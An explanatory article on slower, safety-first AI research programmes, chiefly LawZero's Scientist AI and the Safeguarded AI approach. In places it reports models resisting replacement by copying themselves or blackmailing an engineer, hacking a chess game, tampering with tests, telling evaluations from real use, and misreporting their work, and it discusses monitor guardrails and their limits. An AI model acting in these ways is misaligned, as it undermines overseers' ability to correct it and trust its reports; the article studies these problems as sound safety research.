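# Slower, safety-first research programmes for advanced AI

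## What makes a route to advanced AI slower

A slower, safety-first programme in artificial intelligence (AI) accepts delay, extra cost or lost revenue to settle a question about safety before it builds or releases a more powerful system. Such programmes make up a small part of the field. Most of the money and talent goes to the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These labs study safety too, some of them extensively, but they do so while building each new model and mostly after the model exists.

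Among the slower programmes, LawZero, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are non-profit institutes, Safeguarded AI is a research programme that the British government funds, and Conjecture and Safe Superintelligence are companies. Their founders disagree about much, including whether anyone should build very powerful AI in the foreseeable future, but all set out to change the order in which the frontier labs do things.

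### How a leading model comes about

Work on a large language model begins with pretraining. Developers collect an enormous amount of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a neural network with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm compares this prediction with the actual next token and shifts each weight very slightly in the direction that would have improved it. After trillions of such corrections, the network predicts chemistry papers, court rulings and computer code well. It can do so only because training has stored a good deal of chemistry, law and programming in the weights, without anyone entering it item by item.

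A pretrained model continues text rather than answering questions, so developers add a second stage, post-training. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI when ChatGPT was new, described the steps used then in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. Staff collect prompts and write example answers, and the model trains on those. People then compare pairs of the model's own answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer people prefer. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the main model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the main model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics and programming, an automatic check that the answer is correct or the program passes its tests can replace the human preference. By early 2026, gains in capability were coming increasingly from post-training, according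 to scientists cited in Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

Capability means what a system can do, whether or not it does what its makers intend. Much of the recent gain in capability is in agents, systems that choose actions to bring about outcomes, such as finding and repairing a fault in a large program over several hours. Alignment means getting a system to pursue what its makers and users intend. Paul Christiano, who ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team before moving to ARC, said in an interview (Filan, 2021) that an aligned AI "is trying to do what you want it to do."

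Nobody writes down what the finished model will and will not do at any point in the sequence above. Developers choose the text, the tasks and the scoring, and keep whatever weights score well. If the scoring is flawed, training strengthens behaviour that exploits the flaw. For example, a coding exercise might give full marks to a program that tampers with its own tests. This happens in practice. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded in a September 2026 essay that the company had seen agents misbehave partly because it had filtered out broken training environments imperfectly, and that it still understood only a tiny fraction of what goes on inside its models.

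Developers find out how a model behaves mainly by running it. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that was almost ready for sale. It was better than its predecessor at carrying out long tasks without help, but it did worse on alignment tests and was less honest in telling users what it had done, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports this remark and a pause in training the company's most advanced models.

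Testing may have worked as intended in this episode, but tests cover only the situations that the testers thought of. A more serious problem, noted in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, is that some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. A good test result from such a model is weak evidence of how it will behave with customers. Engineers in other fields have a stronger tool called formal verification, which uses a machine-checked proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement in every case that the underlying mathematical description covers. Nobody can yet do this for the general behaviour of a large language model, partly because nobody has stated the requirement precisely.

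### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the usual name for the extra cost, delay or lost performance of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Alignment tax* traces the field's current use of the idea to Christiano's talk *Current Work in AI Alignment* (2020). Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI had already raised the underlying worry in 2017, when he wrote about the development time that alignment would add.

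In the Alignment Forum's entry on "alignment tax", markovial and Dakara describe two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system works as well as an unaligned one, so there is no reason to deploy the unaligned one. With a maximal tax, alignment makes the system useless, so the choice is between an unaligned system and nothing. They report that Christiano saw two ways to deal with a tax between these extremes. Companies and governments can be willing to accept it, or researchers can reduce it until it is easy to accept.

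The tax can take the form of worse performance. Researchers measure this by giving a model the same general tests before and after safety training and subtracting, which is how *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the whole tax:

tax = score before safety training − score after safety training

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Xie, Huang and colleagues trained a small reasoning model, with 7 billion weights, on short refusals to harmful requests. Its average safety score rose from 38.3% to 99.5%, but its average score on four tests of science, mathematics and general knowledge fell from 57.8% to 18.5%, a loss of 39.3 points. When they instead had the model rephrase the safety examples in its own words before training on them, it scored 48.7% on reasoning and 96.3% on safety. About three quarters of the loss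 had therefore come from the mismatch between the examples and the model rather than from safety itself.

A model with seven billion weights is also a poor guide to frontier models. *The case for a negative alignment tax* quotes an earlier finding that models below roughly 10 billion weights lost ability in alignment training, while larger ones did not. Such training sometimes makes a model more useful. OpenAI's testers on average preferred answers from a post-trained InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those from the pretrained GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together and not assume that more of one must mean less of the other, which seems right for this form of the tax.

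Extra computing can often make up for lost performance, so Leike proposed measuring the tax as the extra computing an aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. If the aligned model must always produce two answers and keep the better, computing doubles and the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of tasks and one on the rest, the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 answers, a tax of 30%. (Leike's post gives 40% for this case, which counts all four answers as extra.) Separate safeguards also require extra computing. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first set of classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous material, raised computing costs by 23.7%.

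Delay is a separate disadvantage because extra computing power cannot make up lost time. Leike recalled that post-training took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3 and about three for later models, because the team could reuse data and code. How much a delay matters depends on the kind of competition. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) imagined a contest in which the first system past some threshold improves so fast that its owner gains a decisive advantage. In that contest, a project whose system is twice as capable and half the price loses if it takes 100 days longer to build. The same delay would hardly matter in an economy that changes over decades.

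In a recent, smaller example, Amodei announced on November 30, 2026 that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve alignment and better protect the weights against theft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Six weeks would use up about half of a three-month lead. Only part of the delay is an alignment tax in the strict sense, since protecting weights against theft doesn't affect the model's goals. Outsiders also have to take the dates on trust because, as Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule.

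A company also gives up revenue when it delays selling a finished model or when its safeguards drive customers elsewhere. For illustration, if a model would earn $1 billion a month, a four-month delay gives up as much as $4 billion, less any spending that customers only postpone until the release. Anthropic held back its Mythos model for that long, from February to June 2026. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later estimated that the delay probably lost Anthropic a good part of a lead of several months. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes the broader claim that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points". Leike cites OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 as an example of customers going elsewhere. It launched with tighter restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less than either, though the products also differed in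 other ways.

Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. A programme with nothing to sell could accept a much higher one. If AI systems did the alignment research for a new model, and that work would cost 1% of the model's budget before any tax, a tax of 1,000% would raise the cost to 11%, which is a lot of money but still affordable. Delay would be harder to accept, because the systems the programme hopes to make safe keep changing while it works.

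### How fast the frontier labs release models

Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, 2026, its fourth Gemini 4 model in roughly seven weeks. Neon replaced Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had introduced on October 1, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. By November 19 OpenAI had released two GPT-6.2 models, which Zvi, a blogger who reviews AI news weekly, listed in the same roundup as the new Anthropic and Google models. One of the two carried the Astra name, so the gap that the shelved GPT-6.1 left in OpenAI's catalogue lasted only weeks.

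Not all of these models are large advances, and frontier labs run late for many reasons. Google's chief executive had said that Gemini 3.5 Pro would arrive in June, but it had still not been released at the start of September. Meanwhile, the company shipped four of its smaller Flash models in 106 days, as Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported. A missed launch date does not make a company's programme a slower one. The pauses of autumn 2026 were deliberate and had a safety purpose, but they do not quite do so either, because OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted work on a line of models whose basic method they meant to keep. Amodei argues that the field should slow down, but still calls a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable.

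### What each programme wants settled first

LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, aims to build a non-agentic AI that would only predict or explain. Its researchers hope to make the system safe by design rather than through corrections after training. It would probably do less well commercially, since customers increasingly pay for agents that carry out the work.

Under Safeguarded AI, software would have to check a mathematical proof that an AI system's actions stay within stated limits before the system could, for instance, run part of an electricity grid. Much of the work comes early, because people must describe the grid and the limits precisely enough for the proof to be meaningful. ARC would keep the neural networks that developers already train, but wants to explain them well enough to predict when a network that has behaved well will stop doing so.

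MIRI spent much of its history on theoretical work about how a highly capable agent would reason and how to give it a goal that it would keep. Conjecture worked towards a bounded system, with deliberate limits on its abilities and reasoning that people can follow. Both organisations came to argue for halting the AI race itself, which is close to the maximum alignment tax, at least for the most powerful systems and for now.

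Safe Superintelligence fits the scheme less neatly. Its founders' first requirement was a working condition rather than a technical result. They would have no products, and therefore no launch dates, while they tried to build a safe AI far beyond human ability. The clearest tax they accepted was lost revenue.

"Slower" refers to the order of the work and the resources it takes, and some of these groups deny that they will finish later. Safe Superintelligence announced in 2024 that it would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. ARC's researchers hope for methods that could work on the frontier labs' own networks, which would reduce the extra work that safety requires of every developer instead of adding a delay. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra gives this argument some support, because OpenAI had paid to train the whole model before it learned that it should not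 sell it. But early safety research saves time only if its results still apply to the systems that exist when it is finished. Leike gave a similar warning about OpenAI's own drop from nine months to three. He said that more capable models will at some point need new alignment techniques, and that practice with the old ones will not shorten that work.

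## LawZero: an AI that predicts but does not act

LawZero would change the first step in building a model, the choice of what the network learns to predict. A language model learns what a person would probably write next, whereas LawZero's proposed system, Scientist AI, would learn how likely a statement is to be true. Training would never reward it for pleasing anyone or for making anything happen. People could use it, for example, to judge whether an agent's next action is too dangerous to allow.

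### Why Bengio changed direction

Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on the deep neural networks that every frontier lab now uses. He had known the arguments about losing control of AI for more than a decade without acting on them. In April 2026, he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that he had assumed the danger was far off, had been busy making AI smarter, and had wanted to feel good about his work. The release of ChatGPT and the thought of his children's future changed his mind. He redirected his research in 2023 and announced LawZero on June 3, 2025.

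By then Bengio could point to specific incidents. *Introducing LawZero* described an experiment in which a model learned that a newer version was about to replace it and secretly embedded its own code where the new version would run. Another model, losing at chess, hacked the computer to win. Anthropic's own documentation for Claude 4 recorded that the model could choose to blackmail an engineer to avoid replacement. Nearly all such cases came from contrived tests, as TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* pointed out, and some tests encouraged misbehaviour by telling the model to pursue its goal at all costs. TIME added that reports from ordinary use had begun to appear.

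Bengio thinks both stages of training can give a model a goal that nobody specified, which he calls implicit agency. Pretraining on human writing plausibly teaches a network to imitate human drives, including the drive to survive. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers for their effect on the people who rate them. AI companies try to train out each bad behaviour as they find it. Bengio calls this a game of cat and mouse and fears that the companies will lose it as models get better at recognising tests.

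LawZero (2025) said at its launch that it had chosen to be a non-profit so that market and government pressure could not compromise its work on safety. It began with more than 15 researchers at Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio also founded. Private donors provided its initial funding, and a later section covers Canadian and German funding. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reported that Bengio had felt desperate three years earlier, but by January 2026 was convinced that people could build AI systems without hidden goals. He credited a line of research rather than a single discovery. Most of that research was mathematics, and it appeared in July in a long paper by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. ARIA, the British agency behind Safeguarded AI, helped fund the paper.

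### Keeping claims apart from facts

LawZero's *Research* page describes agency as a matter of degree, depending on a system's intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the actions open to it. Scientist AI would have no goals of its own, few affordances and as much intelligence as its developers can give it. Bengio compares it to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

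A language model is trained to continue "The Earth is flat" and "The Earth orbits the Sun" alike, as text that somebody wrote. Before Scientist AI is trained, software would rewrite every source as a set of statements that are either true or false, a step Bengio and colleagues call contextualisation. Direct measurements, program outputs and proved theorems would go into the dataset as facts. Nearly everything else would go in as a communication act, a record that a named source said something at a certain time and place. For instance, the Flat Earth Society claims in its FAQ that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 metres per second squared. The dataset would record the true statement that the society said this in 2025. Even "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, could be recorded as the fact "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'".

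If the process stopped there, the system would learn little beyond who says what. Outside mathematics and measured science, bare facts are rare in the data, so statements of the form "X is true" would hardly ever come up in training. The paper therefore requires that whenever a source claims X, the system must also be trained to estimate how probable X is, and to treat the truth of X as one possible hidden cause of the claim.

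Bengio and colleagues expect facts to prevail over gossip as explanations, because one fact can account for many records. If a drug works, that single fact helps to explain the published trials, the prescriptions and the patients' letters, whereas a model that only tracked opinions would have to account for each separately. They acknowledge that this is an assumption. It looks sound for the drug but weaker for subjects on which people mostly repeat what their friends say. For contested moral claims, the authors do not promise convergence on moral truth.

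### Estimating what is true

The Predictor is a neural network that takes a question and returns a probability. Q(y|x) stands for the probability that it gives to statement y in context x. The answer it should give is the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability left after one starts from a prior estimate and takes account of the evidence. Suppose that a fifth of all drugs of some type work, and that a company announces success for 90% of those that work and for 30% of those that don't. For a drug that the company has announced as a success, the calculation takes two lines:

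works and announced: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18; useless but announced: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24

probability that it works, given the announcement: 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24) ≈ 0.43

The announcement raises the probability from 20% to 43%. If a second company with the same habits tested the drug independently and also announced success, the probability would rise to 69%. It would not change if a hundred websites copied the first announcement.

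Scientist AI would aim to do this for every statement that it can express. In symbols, the target is

Pₙ(·) = P₀(· | Dₙ)

Here Dₙ is the dataset of n contextualised records, P₀ is the prior, and the dot stands for any question. The prior covers a huge range of possible causal models of the world and would favour those with short descriptions. Nobody can calculate Pₙ exactly for anything as complicated as the world, so training minimises an error score, J, that equals zero only if Q matches Pₙ on every question. How closely the network matches Pₙ depends on the computing power available.

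Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor of this kind honest in the narrow sense that the prior, the data and the network's limitations determine its answers, regardless of what effects those answers would have. A Predictor can be honest in this sense and still give wrong answers.

One pass through the network gives a quick estimate that may be inconsistent with its other estimates. For harder questions, a second component, the Explainer, proposes possible hidden causes, and the Predictor assigns the probabilities. Suppose a patient has a persistent cough and the question is whether an antibiotic will help. The Explainer proposes a bacterial infection. The Predictor gives this a probability of 70%, and estimates that the antibiotic helps in 80% of cases with an infection and 5% of cases without one. The combined probability is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.575. If the Predictor's quick answer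 had been 90%, training would penalise the disagreement. People can read the proposed causes because they are in ordinary language. Since those causes also affect the final probability, training discourages plausible explanations that don't support the system's conclusion.

Ordinary language models do not reliably have this sort of consistency. *Latent Coherence* (2026), which sets out to test frontier models for it, cites earlier findings that language models violate even simpler rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its denial must add up to 100%.

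### Deciding whether to release an answer

The Predictor does not decide what to do with its own estimates. That job falls to a scaffold, which is ordinary program code that people can read and audit. Before it releases an answer, the scaffold asks the Predictor how likely some specified harm, H, would be if the answer went out, and how likely it would be if the system stayed silent. It compares the two on the log-odds scale, on which a probability p becomes ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if

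log-odds of H with the answer − log-odds of H without it ≥ α

where α is a threshold that the designers choose. Suppose they set α at 1. An answer that raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, so the scaffold withholds it. One that raises the chance from 0.1% to 0.15% adds only 0.4 and goes out.

This guardrail relies on silence being the safe option. A person asking what to do about an overdose may be harmed if the system does not answer, and the paper says that such settings need a separate analysis. Small risks can also accumulate. If ten answers each added 0.4 and the effects summed, the chance of harm would rise from 0.1% to about 5%, even though every answer had passed the check. The paper therefore sets another limit, A_safe, on the added risk of the whole deployment. Somebody has to check or assume that even a perfect Predictor behind this guardrail would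 stay within that limit.

The same check could work on an agent that LawZero did not help build. The agent proposes an action, the Predictor estimates the harm, and the code blocks the action if the estimate is too high. Bengio expects this use to come first because it needs only a prediction, and companies already use monitors on their agents.

### Consequence-invariance

Training could produce any of an enormous number of Predictors, and the safety argument depends on how training selects one. Bengio and colleagues require training to be consequence-invariant, meaning that no part of it may favour a Predictor because of the effects its answers would have. Training on human approval directly violates this requirement.

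Some practices that look harmless also break it. Suppose a city publishes traffic forecasts from two versions of a network and after a month keeps the version with the smaller error. Drivers react to forecasts, so that version may have had the smaller error because it made traffic easier to predict, perhaps by steering drivers away from the same road. Under the paper's rules, the city would have to choose between the versions using only the original dataset. It could add the month's traffic records to the data for a later training run, as ordinary observations. The Predictor can still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Training can correct such a forecast for departing from the posterior, but must not reward it for having a more pleasant outcome.

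The formal definition relies on swapping possible futures. Take a swap, σ, that leaves the past as it was and does not change any prior probability. Turning every future coin toss from heads to tails would be an example. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such swap,

Q(y|x) = Q(σy|σx)

A training process is consequence-invariant if swapping futures makes no difference to how it updates the Predictor. A process that rewarded one outcome would treat two mirror-image futures differently, so it would not be consequence-invariant. The posterior Pₙ meets the requirement, but an untrained network almost certainly does not, which is why the requirement applies to the training process rather than to the network at every moment.

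They illustrate the idea with a marker on a number line. At each tick it moves one step left or right, partly at random and partly in response to the Predictor's published forecast. Left and right are mirror images here, so an invariant Predictor that pushes the marker left at +3 must push it right equally hard at −3. To steer the marker to +5, a Predictor would have to push it right from both places, which would violate invariance. They point out that a Predictor could still steer it to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. They add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist and can be put into words, which they do not analyse, and that invariance is hard to verify from a system's behaviour.

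### The safety theorem

Chance plays a part in training, since the initial weights are random and so is the order of the data. The paper's central result, Theorem 5.26, concerns the probability that this partly random process arrives at a dangerous Predictor. The designers first choose a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight. A Predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe, compared with a system that never answers. The theorem states that, at every training step t,

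νₜ(dangerous Predictors) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The left side is the probability that the Predictor is dangerous after t steps. The right side is based on grouping all possible Predictors into narrow bands of error score. R_shell is the largest fraction of any band that is dangerous before training, and C_bad is the most by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction of any band. If at most one billionth of each band is dangerous before training, and training multiplies that fraction by at most 1,000, the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

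The bound holds because the dangerous fraction during training is at most C_bad × R_shell in each band, and the overall probability is an average over the bands, so it can't be larger than that either. The inequality assumes only that some finite C_bad exists and that training never reaches a Predictor that had no chance of arising at the start. But C_bad could be finite and still so large that C_bad × R_shell is more than 1, in which case the theorem would still be true but would rule nothing out.

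The bound is useful only if both factors are small, and the reasons to think they are lie outside the proof. Consequence-invariance is meant to keep C_bad small, because nothing in training points towards the dangerous Predictors. The optimiser could still drift towards them by accident, for instance if dangerous networks happened to be easier to reach. The argument also requires a prior and a dataset that nobody has slanted towards a harmful result. The paper acknowledges that neither C_bad nor R_shell can be directly computed in practice. For readers who doubt the assumption about C_bad, it offers a weaker result that, with ever more computing, the system becomes as safe as the true posterior behind the same guardrail. This gives no assurance about systems with limited training, which include all real systems.

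The argument for a small R_shell starts from the observation that serious harm usually requires many errors in the same direction. Suppose a harmful plan succeeds only if the Predictor wrongly classifies 20 separate steps as safe, and the chance of each error is 0.1. If the errors are independent, the chance of all 20 is 0.1²⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. In the paper's example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, the harm requires errors on 100 turns of conversation with each of 100 users. With a 0.01 chance of each error, the same calculation gives 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

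These figures depend almost entirely on the assumption that errors are independent, but a network's errors tend to have common causes. If one Predictor in a thousand failed to recognise harm that builds up slowly, and therefore misjudged all 20 steps, the chance of 20 errors would be at least 10⁻³, which is 17 orders of magnitude higher than in the first calculation.

The theorem avoids this mistake because R_shell is by definition the actual fraction of Predictors that make the whole dangerous pattern of errors, whatever connects those errors. Predictors with the blind spot therefore count in full. But this definition makes R_shell very hard to estimate, and the paper gives only a structural argument that it is small. A Predictor can err on an astronomical number of possible questions, and only errors on a particular few would support the plan. An appendix shows that this can make the dangerous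 fraction exponentially small, though the result can fail if the errors that matter for harm barely affect the error score. To make that less likely, the paper requires training to give questions about harm a guaranteed share of the weight.

Bengio and colleagues suggest a way to test their claim that R_shell is small. Researchers could train many Predictors from different random starts and search for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not establish it, since the search might have missed them.

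### What the proof leaves out

The paper does not give a finished algorithm for contextualisation. It specifies what the rewritten data must look like, but leaves open how software could sort humanity's written record into facts and claims without too many mistakes. Its accuracy results hold in the limit of enough data and computing. The theorem does not cover honest errors from too little data or computing, or people who use an honest Predictor to do harm.

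Safety is also defined relative to the posterior. If the dataset held no evidence that a new chemical was toxic, the true posterior would assign it a fairly low probability of harm, and a Predictor that matched the posterior would count as safe even while the chemical was poisoning people. Other matters out of scope include users who craft inputs to fool the system, groups of interacting Predictors, and agents that contain a Predictor. The designers must also choose H. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition of harm good enough to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but they think a guardrail can work with an imperfect one.

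*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, states that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That would mean an alignment tax of zero, at least in performance. The paper argues for a weaker claim, that the same constraints serve both aims and that a good Predictor would in principle retain whatever a language model can predict. The authors say they have not verified this empirically.

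### Objections and replies

Bengio and colleagues would say that a system can change the world through forecasts that millions of people act on without being an agent, because an agent selects an answer for the effects it will have. A weather forecast can empty a beach even though nobody trained the forecasting model to empty beaches. This definition seems right, but it settles whether the system is an agent only if training produces a system without goals. A network might develop a goal by accident and hide it behind sensible explanations. The reply to that worry is again the theorem, whose two numbers have not been measured. The network might also contain knowledge that the Explainer cannot put into words, which is part of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge that ARC posed in 2021. Bengio and colleagues say they have only partly mitigated that problem.

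A prediction can also change what it predicts. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) imagines a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, while her investors wait to read the answer. If the system predicts 10%, they don't invest and the prediction is correct. If it predicts 90%, they invest and that prediction is correct too. An answer of 80% would also be correct, though precariously. A system that must give one number therefore has to choose among the three on some basis other than accuracy, and its choice affects the founder's chance of success.

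Bengio and colleagues keep this decision away from the Predictor. For any announcement that the scaffold might make, the Predictor estimates what would follow, and there is only one correct estimate. The scaffold then looks for an announcement q that remains true once made:

q = Q(y | x, if the system announces q)

If there are several self-consistent answers, the system chooses among them by a written rule that people can audit, such as taking the one with the least predicted harm. Heitzig would rather the system not choose, and proposes that it report a set of probabilities according to a fixed mathematical rule. In the start-up example, the version of that rule that includes every self-consistent answer gives a range from 10% to 90%. This is impartial, but the founder learns very little from it. When a single number is necessary, someone has to decide how to choose it, and it is better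 to put that decision in readable code than in a network's weights.

Critics have also doubted that a system that never acts could be much of a scientist. One argued in *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* that learning causes requires intervening in the world, since two things can be correlated because either one causes the other or because a third thing causes both. On this view, labs whose systems can explore will always be ahead. A commenter replied that causes generally come before their effects and that people's causal language is usually right. The critic answered that such a system would merely index what humans already know.

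The paper has a better reply than the commenter's. Its dataset would include the results of other people's experiments, and a randomised trial gives evidence about causes no matter who runs it. The scaffold may also use tools, run simulations and look things up, as long as nobody trains the Predictor to steer the world through them. The critic's point about speed is harder to answer, because a system that learns by trial and error can choose its next experiment and adapt immediately.

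TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports Bengio's remark to the *Guardian* that a guardrail AI must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors. This invites another objection, that a company with such a guardrail would already have a system as capable as the agent and so would not need the agent. Part of the answer is that judging a proposed action is often easier than thinking of it. But an agent that knows far more than its guardrail about, say, computer security could still propose something whose danger the guardrail fails to see. If the weaker Predictor recognises its own uncertainty, it should block the action, which leaves the company with a safe agent whose actions are repeatedly blocked.

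Bengio accepts that the untrusted agent is redundant in the longer run and wants to replace it. He told Wiblin that the step after the guardrail is to turn the Predictor itself into an agent. A program would query the Predictor for how likely each available action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and would pick an action on that basis. This is also his reply to the complaint that the world wants agents and Scientist AI isn't one. He believes similar mathematics can provide similar guarantees for the agent, but the July paper does not include them, and LawZero describes the extension as current research.

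Anyone else with access to the Predictor could do the same and leave out the safety goal. With a few lines of code, they could have it rate a thousand possible actions and then carry out the one that best served their own goal. The guarantees do not rule this out, as the paper's abstract makes clear. The critic of Scientist AI raised a milder version of this point, that a system asked how to cure cancer might return a plan that involves building an agent. A guardrail could catch that plan if it rated the agent as dangerous, but whoever controls the system can switch the guardrail off. Even a guardrail that stays on has limits. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) proved that, for certain kinds of contest, an AI unable to tell defenders from attackers cannot give defenders all the help they need while keeping attackers from their best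 strategy.

Now that Bengio sees a way to avoid an accidental loss of control, he thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably the more likely danger. He concedes that this part of the problem has no technical solution. He wants a treaty under which countries would develop advanced AI only by safe methods, refrain from using it to dominate others and share the benefits. By late 2026 he was also asking companies, governments and lab employees to stop developing ever more capable systems, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

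### Experiments so far

LawZero has published no results from a Scientist AI trained at scale. The most detailed experiment on its research page, by Damiano Fornasiere and colleagues, used existing Llama, Olmo and Qwen language models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activations at one sentence of a text, either by switching some of them off, a technique called dropout, or by adding random noise. Then they asked the model a multiple-choice question about which sentence they had disturbed, or how. All the models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy, and they could learn to tell dropout from noise when the prompt included labelled examples. Qwen3-32B could tell them apart to some extent without examples, and did better when the disturbance was stronger.

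The result matters because developers have used dropout during training, while noise is sometimes added when a model is in use. A model that can distinguish the two might be able to infer whether it is in training and behave accordingly. The result strengthens Bengio's case against relying on behavioural tests, but it is not evidence that a Predictor trained with LawZero's method would be honest or match a frontier model.

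The paper describes tests that would bear on those questions. Researchers could give a trained Predictor pairs of statements, one that X is true and one that somebody said X, and check whether it distinguishes them. They could also rephrase or translate a question and check whether the probability stays the same. The full design calls for training the Predictor from scratch on contextualised data, but the authors think that retraining an existing language model with the new objective could provide early evidence. At its launch, LawZero similarly planned to demonstrate the method on open-source models first and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to fund a version at the scale of the frontier labs.

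That version would cost billions of dollars, and by April 2026 LawZero had raised about $35 million. Bengio told Wiblin that the method could reuse most of the labs' existing techniques and data, and that the companies had not adopted it partly because he had not yet published the mathematics, which he has since done. On July 27, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale.

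## Safeguarded AI: mathematical proof before deployment

LawZero's guardrail would block an action if a neural network estimated that it was too dangerous. Safeguarded AI began with the stricter rule that an AI system could not act without a checked proof of safety. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds ambitious research, started the programme in 2024. By mid-2026 ARIA had dropped much of the original plan, mainly because frontier models had improved faster than it expected.

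### Specification, world model and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, described the approach behind the programme. David Dalrymple, who goes by davidad, was the programme's first director, and Bengio was one of his co-authors. They call an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three components. A specification states precisely which effects are acceptable. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs would affect its surroundings. A verifier works out whether the system meets the specification in the world model, and issues a certificate that other people can check. The guarantee has the form

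probability of violating the specification, according to the world model ≤ δ

A complete proof makes δ zero. If nobody can find one, a proof that δ is at most one in a million may still be good enough. Dalrymple and colleagues would like societies to decide how much risk is acceptable, ideally through public deliberation.

The AI system can remain a black box. If it proposes a schedule for a power grid, the verifier can check the schedule without examining how the system produced it.

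Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot give this kind of assurance. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without trouble probably fails less than once in a million miles, but that estimate holds only until other drivers learn they can cut in front of it. The paper compares AI with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and engineers brought the rate below 0.4% per decade once they had better theory.

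The paper grades world models, specifications and verifiers by strength. The weakest world model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. Stronger ones are causal models that human experts have fully audited, or models proved to follow from the laws of physics. Specifications range from a plain-English rule that another AI interprets to a complete formal account of everything people might want, which nobody expects to write soon. The paper rates verifiers from 0 to 10. Ordinary testing and automated red-teaming, in which software searches for inputs that make the system misbehave, reach level 5 at most. The paper calls for level 8 or above, where the verifier at least provides a measure of how much remains unchecked.

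This work is expensive at first, but developers could reuse much of it, which would make the alignment tax much lower for later systems than for the first. A company has to repeat its safety tests for every new AI model, whereas a good world model of a hospital's electricity supply would work for any AI that manages it.

### A tank that never overflows, on paper

Suppose an AI system controls the inlet of a water tank that overflows above a level of 10. A tenth of the water drains away at each step, the AI lets in up to 0.5, and rain adds up to 0.2. The world model is

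next level = 0.9 × level + inflow + disturbance

and the specification is that the level must never pass 10. From a level of 10, the worst case is

0.9 × 10 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 9.7

Lower starting levels give lower results, so if the tank starts at 10 or less, its next level is at most 9.7. That is also below 10, so the same reasoning applies to every later step, and the tank never overflows. This one-line proof covers every starting level up to 10, every sequence of showers and every decision the AI could make within its limit, which no number of tests could do.

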